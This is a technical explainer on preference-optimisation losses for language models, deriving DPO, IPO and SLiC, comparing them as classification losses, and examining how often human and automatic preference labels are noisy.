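# IPO, SLiC and the family of preference losses: overfitting and robustness to noisy labels

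## Learning from pairs of responses, and where the labels go wrong

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people prefer. Each training example contains a prompt, a pair of responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator chose. Until 2023 the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the recorded choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, using the same logistic loss as ordinary logistic regression. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss instead, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), in the version that most comparisons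 use, has a hinge loss.

The three losses differ in how strongly they update the model on pairs it already ranks as the label does and on pairs it ranks the opposite way. This difference matters most when labels are unreliable, as many are.

### From a pair to a loss

A preference dataset is a list of triplets (x, y_w, y_l), where x is a prompt, y_w is the preferred or "winning" response, and y_l is the rejected or "losing" one. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the capital of Australia. The preferred response names Canberra and explains its origin as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. The rejected response names Sydney, "as it is the largest city".

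RLHF starts from a reward r(x, y), a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. It looks for the policy π (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the frozen model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. If β were zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

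This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Write both terms as a single average over π and divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. Up to a constant, that is itself a KL divergence, between π and the distribution

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

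where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so π_opt is the answer: the reference policy, reweighted towards high reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it runs over every possible response. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

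The link to the data is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response a sigmoid of the difference in reward:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels in the difference, and only log-probabilities remain. With the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt, two definitions cover everything that follows:

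h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

z = β · h

The log-ratio gap h measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The margin z is βh. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(z), so maximum likelihood minimises −log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is the DPO loss. IPO and the normalised hinge loss are other functions of z.

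Some made-up log-probabilities for the Australian pair show the quantities at work:

| Response | log π_ref | log π after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (preferred) | −24 | −21 | +3 |
| Sydney (rejected) | −15 | −17 | −2 |

The gap h is 3 − (−2) = 5. With β = 0.1, the margin z is 0.5, the implied probability that people prefer Canberra is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training, h is always zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.5, the same policy has z = 2.5 and an implied probability of 0.92. Both values of β are commonly used. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried both in *ROPO* and found 0.1 best for dialogue and 0.5 best for summarisation.

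The policy in this example is still about 55 times as likely to produce the Sydney answer as the Canberra one (exp(4) ≈ 55). A positive margin means only that the policy has moved in the right direction relative to the reference. If the annotator had chosen the wrong response, the same log-probabilities would give h = −5, z = −0.5 and a loss of 0.97, and training would make the Sydney answer more likely relative to the Canberra one.

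### One label for each pair

A Bradley-Terry probability describes how often a population of judges, or one judge asked many times, would prefer one response to another. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the observed preference is 0 or 1 whatever the true probability. If 70% of people would choose y_w, the dataset records a win for y_w with probability 0.7 and a win for y_l with probability 0.3. Preferences are called deterministic when one response always wins, either in truth or only in the sample. With one label per pair, every preference in the dataset looks deterministic.

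Much of the research in this field relies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. (For the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.) The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference, kept no ties, and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight, so a narrow preference counts as much in the loss as an obvious one.

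### Flips, near-ties and errors that depend on content

The simplest model of a bad label is a random flip. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, take a clean dataset and reverse each label with the same probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the pair contains. This describes errors such as misclicks and lapses of attention. It's also the easiest case to analyse, which is partly why so many theorems and experiments use it.

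In Im and Li's model of uncertain labels, annotators make more mistakes when the two responses are close in quality. They pick the better response with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the true difference in reward and ω is a temperature. With ω = 1, the chance of picking the worse response is 5% when the difference is 3, and 45% when it is 0.2. There is evidence that judges do disagree more when responses are close. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), agreement between GPT-4 and human judges rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in win rate between the two competing models widened. Close pairs are also common, because developers often sample both responses from the same model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) gives this as the reason most preference data has low preference strength.

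People also disagree on pairs where each judge has a clear preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes by hand, using 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets. Annotators wanted different lengths and formatting, had different tastes in creative requests, and disagreed over whether the model should have refused or which of two refusals was better. A single reward function can represent two groups with firm, opposite views only as a near-tie. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) names six sources of unreliable labels in a subset of HH and describes a related case, in which annotators agree about what a response contains but differ on how serious a fault it is.

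Errors that depend on content are harder to deal with because they push training in the same direction, so more labels of the same kind will not average them out. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A model trained on such labels learns to favour links. Model judges also make systematic errors. Lambert notes that GPT-4 and similar models favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, and the MT-Bench study found that most of the judges it tested favoured whichever response came first.

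Simulations mostly leave out such errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate random flips, near-ties, and Gaussian noise in the reward of each response. The Gaussian noise is meant to imitate an inaccurate reward model, but unlike a bias toward length or dead links, it does not consistently favor one kind of response. Zhu and colleagues define a separate flip probability for every pair, which could represent such a bias, but they study only a constant rate and a rate set by the difference in reward.

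Gao and colleagues count a label as noise whenever it disagrees with the "gold" reward model that they treat as the truth, so a minority vote on a near-tie is an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same vote is an ordinary draw from the distribution that DPO assumes, and the logistic loss already allows for it. Their calibration gives an idea of how many labels this affects. They needed a temperature of 0.9 to reach a noise rate of 20% on a Reddit summarisation dataset (TL;DR), and temperatures of 0.75 and 1.06 gave 25% and 30% on the helpfulness half of HH. A temperature of 1 is the Bradley-Terry model itself. So if the gold scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, which the set-up does not guarantee, annotators who made no mistakes would still produce "noise" of a little over 20% on the summaries and almost 30% on the dialogues.

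### How many labels are wrong?

Papers on robust preference training often begin with the claim that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The range comes from the abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper. Liang and colleagues repeat it with seven citations, but these are Gao and colleagues' paper and the six works from which it drew its table of noise rates, so together they provide only the evidence in that table.

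Only one row of that table concerns human labellers. It gives 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chat models. But the 58 human judges in the MT-Bench study were mostly graduate students, whom the study classes as experts. Two judges agreed 81% of the time with ties left out, and 63% with ties included. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives 19 and 37, so the row counts any disagreement between two experts as an error. The 37% includes cases where one expert called a tie and the other did not. MT-Bench is also a test set, not a collection of training pairs.

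In all the other rows, the labeller is a machine. AI judges disagree with a reference standard between 15% and about 41% of the time, and reward models between 21% and 37%. Where the standard is human choice, any disagreement is counted as the machine's error. These rates don't measure how many human labels in HH or TL;DR are wrong.

Im and Li cite a different figure, more than 25% noise in HH, from *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. The second paper refers to "incorrect and ambiguous preferences" together, so this figure, too, may well mix mistakes with near-ties.

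Direct measurements of agreement are more reliable. For HH, Anthropic found about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers and called this poor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 77% (± 2) agreement between researchers and labellers in the 2020 summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, where the researchers kept in close touch with the labellers. It also reports 72.6% (± 1.5) agreement between screened labellers in a 2022 project on following instructions. Some of the apparent noise comes from asking labellers to judge two things at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness alone and 66.53% on safety alone.

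If two annotators disagree on 27.4% of pairs, the average flip rate (the probability that an annotator goes against the better response) is between 16% and 27.4%. This assumes that errors are independent and that no pair misleads a majority. The lower limit applies when every pair is equally hard, because two annotators who each err with probability ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The upper limit applies when some pairs are pure toss-ups and the rest are perfectly clear, in which case 55% of all pairs would be toss-ups.

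| Judgements compared | Agreement | Average flip rate consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench experts, ties left out | 81% | 11–19% |
| Summaries, researchers and labellers | 77% | 13–23% |
| Instruction following, labellers | 72.6% | 16–27% |
| Crowdworkers, helpfulness alone | 69.0% | 19–31% |
| Crowdworkers, safety alone | 66.5% | 21–33% |
| HH, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25–37% |
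| Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% | 26–38% |

These ranges come from arithmetic on the published agreement rates, and they apply to the researchers' rows only if researchers err as often as labellers. A flip rate of 20 to 40% is therefore plausible for loosely supervised crowd work but probably too high for careful annotation. At the upper end of each range, most of the "flips" are toss-ups, with no right answer to reverse. The calculation can also miss content errors, because two annotators who both prefer a response with a dead link will agree with each other.

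Human labels are also not always better than automatic ones when the two disagree. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compares an automatic quality score with human choices on 5,200 pairs and finds that they agree on about 68%. On the disputed pairs, models trained on the score's labels did better than models trained on the human labels.

Most of these measurements date from 2020 to 2023 and concern human annotators, but Lambert reports that today's popular datasets are mainly synthetic, with a strong model as the judge. Some datasets have no judge. For two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the preferred responses from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. These labels record which model wrote each response, so they are wrong whenever the small model gave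 the better answer.

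## The squared loss of IPO

DPO's logistic loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and IPO came out of an attempt to do without that model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted in 2023), Azar, Rowland and colleagues wrote one objective in terms of preference probabilities alone. They showed that RLHF and DPO are special cases of it when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and derived IPO as another case. They were partly motivated by their argument that DPO overfits when preferences look certain, discussed in a separate section below.

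### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

Fix a prompt, and leave it out of the notation. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y to response y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, for example an earlier model. The ΨPO objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

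The objective compares the policy's response with a response from μ. The function Ψ, which can be any non-decreasing function, sets the value of a given probability that the policy's response wins. The coefficient τ has the same role as β in the RLHF objective.

Suppose first that Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The log-odds function inverts the sigmoid, so the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ is r(y) minus the mean reward of μ's responses. That mean doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is, up to a constant, reward minus a KL penalty. This is the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum. If the Bradley-Terry model fails, this version of ΨPO can differ from DPO. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO still leads to the policy that RLHF would reach with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, provided that a finite best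 fit exists.

IPO is the case Ψ(q) = q, and it takes its name from this identity function. Its objective is the policy's probability of winning against a response from μ, minus the penalty. The average of p(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ from μ, written p(y ≻ μ), takes the place of the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents IPO as RLHF with an average win probability as the reward, but it averages over responses from π_ref rather than μ.

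The two choices of Ψ weight improvements very differently. Raising the probability of winning from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases them by 2.3. Under the identity, the same increases are 0.1 and 0.009.

### From the best policy to a squared loss

The exact solution of the RLHF problem carries over, with p(y ≻ μ) as the reward and τ as the coefficient:

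π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z.

Write h(y, y′) for the log-ratio gap with y in the place of the preferred response and y′ in the place of the rejected one. Z cancels in the gap, as it did for DPO, and at the optimum

h(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ.

Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can be larger than 1/τ. Under the log-odds there is no such bound.

At this point the derivation of DPO brings in the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Azar and colleagues treat the equation as a regression problem instead, and minimise the average squared error over pairs drawn from μ:

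E[(h(y, y′) − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ)²].

The policy π_opt brings this to zero.

### Why a single label is enough

Nobody can compute that loss from an ordinary dataset. Estimating p(y ≻ μ) would take many comparisons of y with other responses, and most datasets have one. Azar and colleagues put the recorded label in the place of the whole difference. With I = 1 if the annotator chose y and I = 0 otherwise, the loss becomes

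E[(h(y, y′) − I/τ)²].

Averaged over all pairs, the two losses differ only by a constant. The proof relies on a symmetry between y and y′. For a particular pair, the average label can differ from the difference in win probability. If y and y′ are equally good, for example, the label averages 1/2, while the difference in win probability is zero.

The gap is h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′), where a(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and p_y is short for p(y ≻ μ). Both squares expand into h², a constant, and a cross term, so we only need to compare the cross terms.

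- **With the label.** For a given y, the label averages p_y, so E[a(y) · I] = E[a(y) · p_y]. For a given y′, it averages the chance that y′ loses, so E[a(y′) · I] = E[a(y′) · (1 − p_y′)]. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the difference between the two is E[a(y) · (2p_y − 1)].
- **With the win probabilities.** Multiplying out (a(y) − a(y′))(p_y − p_y′) gives four terms. Two of them average E[a(y) · p_y] each. The other two each average −E[a(y)] · E[p_y], because y and y′ are independent, and E[p_y] is 1/2, because two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The total is again E[a(y) · (2p_y − 1)].

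The same policy therefore minimises both losses. The proof assumes that the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. The recipe behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 breaks this assumption because it takes preferred responses from a large model and rejected ones from a small model. Developers can still train with the squared loss on such data, but the policy that minimises it need not be the one that the ΨPO objective defines.

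One step remains. Each recorded choice supplies two training terms: the pair in the order (y_w, y_l) with label 1, and in the order (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Using both reduces the variance of the loss. With h = h(y_w, y_l), their average is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss for one pair is **(h − 1/(2τ))²**.

### A fixed target for every pair

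The loss is zero when the log-ratio gap is exactly 1/(2τ), and it rises on both sides. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by exp(5) ≈ 148 and no more. The Canberra pair from the previous section, with h = 5, already meets this target. DPO with β = 0.1 still has a loss of 0.47 on it and would widen the gap. If training on other pairs raised h to 7, the IPO gradient would lower it toward 5.

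Multiplying the loss by τ and dropping the constant gives τh² − h. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar form in its code. The −h term lowers the loss in proportion to the gap, and the τh² term adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy that grows with the square of the gap.

The target of 1/(2τ) is for a single label. If τ = 0.1 and 70% of annotators prefer y to y′, then 70% of the pair's labels have a target of +5 and 30% have a target of −5, so the average target is 2. In general, the average target for a pair is (p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)/τ, which is near zero when annotators are almost evenly split.

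Pairs that share a response can have targets that conflict. Take three responses that μ produces equally often, with τ = 0.1:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Target from this pair alone | Gap at the IPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 0.5 | −1 |
| A and C | 55% | 0.5 | 2 |
| B and C | 95% | 4.5 | 3 |

The gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the three targets can't all be met: the target for A and C is 0.5, but the other two add up to 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. The optimum follows the average win probabilities, which are 0.53 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.33 for C. IPO would therefore move the model from A towards B, even though a majority prefers A to B, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does.

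Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed μ prevents this for all preferences. A μ chosen to suit the preferences can put such a majority winner first. In the example, A comes first if C makes up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. But for any number of responses above two, they also construct consistently ordered preferences under which the choice of μ can put the best response anywhere except last. IPO keeps the right order for every μ if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Every Bradley-Terry model has this property.

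DPO would also put B first here. Setting the derivative of its average loss to zero shows that the fitted rewards must reproduce each response's average win probability, so a response with a higher p(y ≻ μ) gets a higher reward. Given the true preference probabilities, DPO and IPO order the responses the same way relative to the reference policy but differ in how far they move their probabilities.

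The Canberra pair is at its target, although the policy still favours Sydney. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. Here the reference policy favours Sydney by 9, so reaching the target would reverse the order only if τ were below about 0.056.

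*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so each probability can drift from its reference value. Log-probabilities of −34 for Canberra and −30 for Sydney also give h = 5 and a loss of zero, although both answers are far less likely than before training.

### When the solution is unique

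If both answers lose probability, other responses must gain it. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss determines the whole policy when the data are complete, meaning that μ and π_ref can produce exactly the same set of responses. Among policies over that set, π_opt is then the only minimum of the loss, local or global. To see why, we can write the policy as a softmax of one score per response. Gaps are differences of scores, so the loss is a convex quadratic function of the scores. It is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

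Their counterexample has three responses and a uniform reference policy. μ produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never produces y₃, so the loss fixes only the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂). If that ratio should be 3, the policies (60%, 20%, 20%) and (3%, 1%, 96%) both minimize the loss, though the second puts nearly all its probability on y₃, which no annotator has judged. The true optimum depends on p(y₃ ≻ μ), which can't be estimated from the data.

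The counterexample always applies to language models, because a prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses and the dataset typically has two of them. The theorem also assumes one free score per response, whereas a neural network computes all its scores from shared weights, and the loss is not convex in those weights. The probabilities of the unjudged responses depend on where training starts, how long it runs, and how the network generalises. DPO has the same gap in its guarantees, since its loss also depends on the policy only through h.

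### One loss in several notations

Later papers write the IPO loss in at least four other ways, and the same symbol can have opposite meanings in different papers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes the loss as (z − 1)², where z = βh is the margin. With β = 2τ, this equals 4τ²(h − 1/(2τ))². The minimum is the same, and the factor of 4τ² acts like a change of learning rate under plain gradient descent.

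Two papers set β = τ instead and write (z − 1/2)²: *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). *Cal-DPO* (2024) keeps the original form but renames τ as β. Chen and colleagues use β for 1/τ, so a larger β means weaker regularisation.

| Form of the loss | Used in | β in terms of τ | Target for h if β = 0.1 |
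|---|---|---|---|
| (βh − 1)² | Raheja and Pochhi | 2τ | 10 |
| (βh − 1/2)² | *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* | τ | 5 |
| (h − 1/(2β))² | *Cal-DPO* | τ | 5 |
| (h − β/2)² | Chen and colleagues | 1/τ | 0.05 |

A statement that an experiment ran IPO "with β = 0.1" therefore means little until the form of the loss is known.

The letter Ψ can also cause confusion, because papers use it for two different functions. In the original ΨPO objective, Ψ acts on a preference probability, and for IPO it is the identity. Raheja and Pochhi define the ΨPO objective as the average of a convex function Ψ(z) of the margin, which gives Ψ(z) = (z − 1)² for IPO. Their Ψ is the training loss, written f(z) here, and belongs to the family that Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) define in *Generalized Preference Optimization*.

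The label I could replace the probability p above because the average of I is p. This substitution does not generalize to a curved Ψ, because the average of Ψ(I) is then not Ψ(p). When Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(I) is also infinite, since each label is 0 or 1.

IPO's squared loss contains no logistic term, and the KL penalty enters through the target 1/(2τ). *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) describes IPO as DPO with an added regularisation term, which the derivation does not support.

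### Sampling from the current policy

Everything so far depends on μ, the source of the responses. Calandriello and colleagues remove that dependence by drawing both responses from the policy in training. A separately trained preference model supplies the labels, and the loss is the same squared loss. The gradient ignores the effect of the policy on the sampling. Where this procedure, online IPO, comes to rest, the policy satisfies

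π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy now appears on both sides because it competes with itself. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, each of two policies has a payoff equal to its probability of winning, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus τ times its opponent's.

In the example with A, B and C, if the reference policy is uniform, offline IPO puts 71% of the probability on B and 26% on A. The equilibrium puts about 54% on A and 41% on B, because B's large wins over C count for less as C becomes rare.

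Munos and colleagues earlier designed an algorithm for this game, Nash Mirror Descent (Nash-MD), in which the policy competes with a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Without the reference policy in the mixture, this is plain self-play. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, in this case, online IPO and the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD have the same average update, up to a constant factor. If the mixture contains the reference policy, the matching variant of IPO, IPO-MD, has the same resting points as Nash-MD but takes different steps towards them. DPO has no such equivalence, since with only two responses, online DPO and online IPO have different resting points unless annotators are evenly split.

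The equivalence concerns small gradient steps. In practice, developers often work in rounds, repeatedly sampling from the current model, collecting labels and training. Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which every round reaches the exact IPO optimum. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, the reference policy is uniform, and all samples come from the current policy. If the reference stays fixed, the policy oscillates without settling whenever a/τ exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73, so a = 0.3 with τ = 0.1 is enough. If the latest model becomes the new reference each round, the policy never settles. When preferences are strongly transitive with strict differences, updating the reference this way drives the policy towards a single response.

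Simulations on 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive preference matrices showed both patterns. Chen and colleagues built these small matrices from human ratings of four responses per prompt and trained no language model on them. The simulations therefore confirm the mathematics but do not measure how often real training runs behave this way.

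## The hinge loss of SLiC and the general family

SLiC is older than DPO and IPO, and its first version did not use human preferences. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model usually learns from one reference text per prompt, such as one summary per article, and it does not reliably learn to give its better outputs a higher probability. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step, produces worse text when it keeps too many of them. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) added a training stage to correct how the model ranks its outputs.

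### Three versions of the hinge

In that stage, the fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training prompt. A similarity score then ranks them by comparing the model's internal representations of each candidate and of the reference text, over spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. If y₊ is the more similar of two candidates and y₋ the less similar, the loss for the pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y₊|x) + log π(y₋|x)).

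This is a hinge loss, which decreases linearly as y₊ gains log-probability relative to y₋ and is zero once the difference reaches the margin δ. A second term, either cross-entropy on the reference text or a KL penalty, kept the model near its fine-tuned state. Zhao and colleagues also tried a margin proportional to the difference in similarity, which requires less separation between nearly equal candidates. The fixed margin did slightly better, raising the average summarisation score by 4.27%, compared with 3.63% for the proportional margin.

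Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, put human preferences in the place of similarity. Their loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

The last term, with weight λ, is ordinary supervised training on a text y_ref, which can be the human-written reference or the best of the model's own samples. It has the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. The pairs can come straight from a human preference dataset. Alternatively, the model writes eight responses per prompt, and a separate ranking model, trained on the human choices, picks winners in a small tournament. That ranking model agreed with 73% of held-out human choices, so labels produced this way also contain its errors.

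The third version comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to RSO. They focused mainly on where the pairs come from. They draw responses from the fine-tuned model and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its estimated reward and r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. The accepted responses approximately follow the policy that RLHF would reach.

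To compare losses on these pairs, they rewrote the SLiC hinge in the form of DPO. They set γ = 1/δ and multiplied the hinge by γ, which gives max(0, 1 − γ[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]). They then replaced each log-probability with a log-ratio to the reference policy. The result, max(0, 1 − γh), is the normalised hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) with γ in place of β. They tuned γ separately from the β used for sampling, and interpreted a larger γ as more trust in the labels.

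Replacing log-probabilities with log-ratios changes which pairs affect training. In the Canberra example, the reference policy gives the Sydney answer a log-probability 9 higher than the Canberra answer. With δ = 1, the raw hinge reaches zero when the Canberra answer leads by 1, which takes a log-ratio gap of h = 10. The normalised hinge with β = 0.1 happens to reach zero at the same point. If the annotator had wrongly chosen Sydney, the raw hinge would be zero from the start, because Sydney already leads by 9, and the bad label would have no effect. The normalised hinge would start at a loss of 1, as it does for every pair, and training would widen Sydney's lead until the log-ratio gap in its favour reached 10.

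### Four losses called SLiC

Papers use the name "SLiC" for all of these losses and for a fourth, the raw hinge without the supervised term. Liu and colleagues use this fourth loss in their experiments, where they dropped the supervised term because it made no significant difference to their final results. The loss does not include the starting model, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. Tang and colleagues use the name for the normalised hinge. They say they leave out the supervised term, but their loss also differs from the original by including a reference policy in the hinge.

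| Loss | Applied to | Term besides the hinge | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC, 2022 | Log-probabilities | Cross-entropy or KL | Similarity to a reference text |
| SLiC-HF | Log-probabilities | Cross-entropy | Humans or a ranking model |
| "SLiC" in Liu and colleagues | Log-probabilities | None | Ranking model |
| "SLiC" in Tang and colleagues | Log-ratios to the reference policy | None | Any preference dataset |

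A finding about the normalised hinge therefore need not hold for SLiC-HF, particularly if it depends on distance from the reference policy.

### Preference learning as classification

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as a logistic regression and SLiC as "almost" a support vector machine, the classifier most associated with the hinge loss. A standard support vector machine also penalises large weights, which makes it choose the widest margin between the classes. The normalised hinge has no such term, so all policies with z ≥ 1 on every pair have the same loss.

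Generalised Preference Optimisation (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, extends this comparison to a whole family of losses. It treats reward learning as binary classification. The input is a pair of responses (y₁, y₂), and the label ℓ is +1 if the annotator chose y₁ and −1 otherwise. The classifier predicts the sign of r(y₁) − r(y₂). Its error rate, called the 0-1 loss, is no use for gradient descent because it is flat almost everywhere. Classification methods therefore minimise another function, f(ℓ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂))), which falls as the prediction moves in the right direction. With the preferred response always written first, the loss is

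E[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))].

The GPO recipe replaces the difference in reward with the margin z = βh, which gives E[f(z)]. This step does not require the Bradley-Terry model. As in the derivation of DPO, reward functions and policies correspond one to one, up to a constant in the reward, so minimising over policies is equivalent to minimising over rewards. The policy that minimises E[f(z)] is therefore the one RLHF would reach with the reward that minimises the classification loss.

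Tang and colleagues list six losses from the classification literature. Three of them correspond to existing preference methods.

| Loss | f(z) | Slope for large positive z | Minimiser for a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | Negative, shrinking like −exp(−z) | None: falls forever |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | Positive and growing, 2(z − 1) | z = 1 |
| Hinge (normalised SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | Zero beyond z = 1 | Any z ≥ 1 |
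| Exponential | exp(−z) | Negative, −exp(−z) | None: falls forever |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | Zero beyond z = 1 | Any z ≥ 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | Negative, shrinking like −2exp(−2z) | None: falls forever |

The third column shows what each loss does to a pair that the policy already ranks well. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep widening the gap, with ever weaker gradients. The hinge and the truncated quadratic stop widening it, and the squared loss pulls it back. The argument about overfitting in the next section depends on these differences.

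The Savage loss is not convex, although the GPO paper presents all six losses as convex and its analysis assumes that f is convex with a negative slope at zero. The Savage loss lies between 0 and 1, and a convex function on the whole real line can't be bounded above unless it is constant. Its second derivative changes sign at z = −log 2 ≈ −0.69, and the curve flattens to the left of that point. A pair that the policy ranks strongly against its label therefore has almost no influence, which is why the Savage loss has a reputation for robustness to outliers.

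Tang and colleagues cite a theorem that if f is convex with a negative slope at zero, and each pair can have its own prediction, minimizing the loss gives a classifier that predicts the majority preference on every pair. The theorem doesn't cover the Savage loss, but a short calculation gives the same result. Since 1/(1 + exp(z)) = 1 − σ(z), the Savage loss is (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of a predicted probability, also known as the Brier score. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, the average loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where q = σ(z). This is smallest at q = p, as is the average logistic loss.

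### Near the reference policy, smooth losses resemble IPO

At the start of training, z is zero for every pair. While the policy stays close to the reference, a second-order Taylor expansion around zero describes any smooth loss in the family:

E[f(z)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[h] + ½ f″(0) · β² · E[h²].

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term falls as the average log-ratio gap rises, so minimising it moves the policy towards the preferred responses. The third term is smallest when every gap is zero, so minimising it pulls the policy back towards the reference. Near the start of training, the regularisation comes from this squared term.

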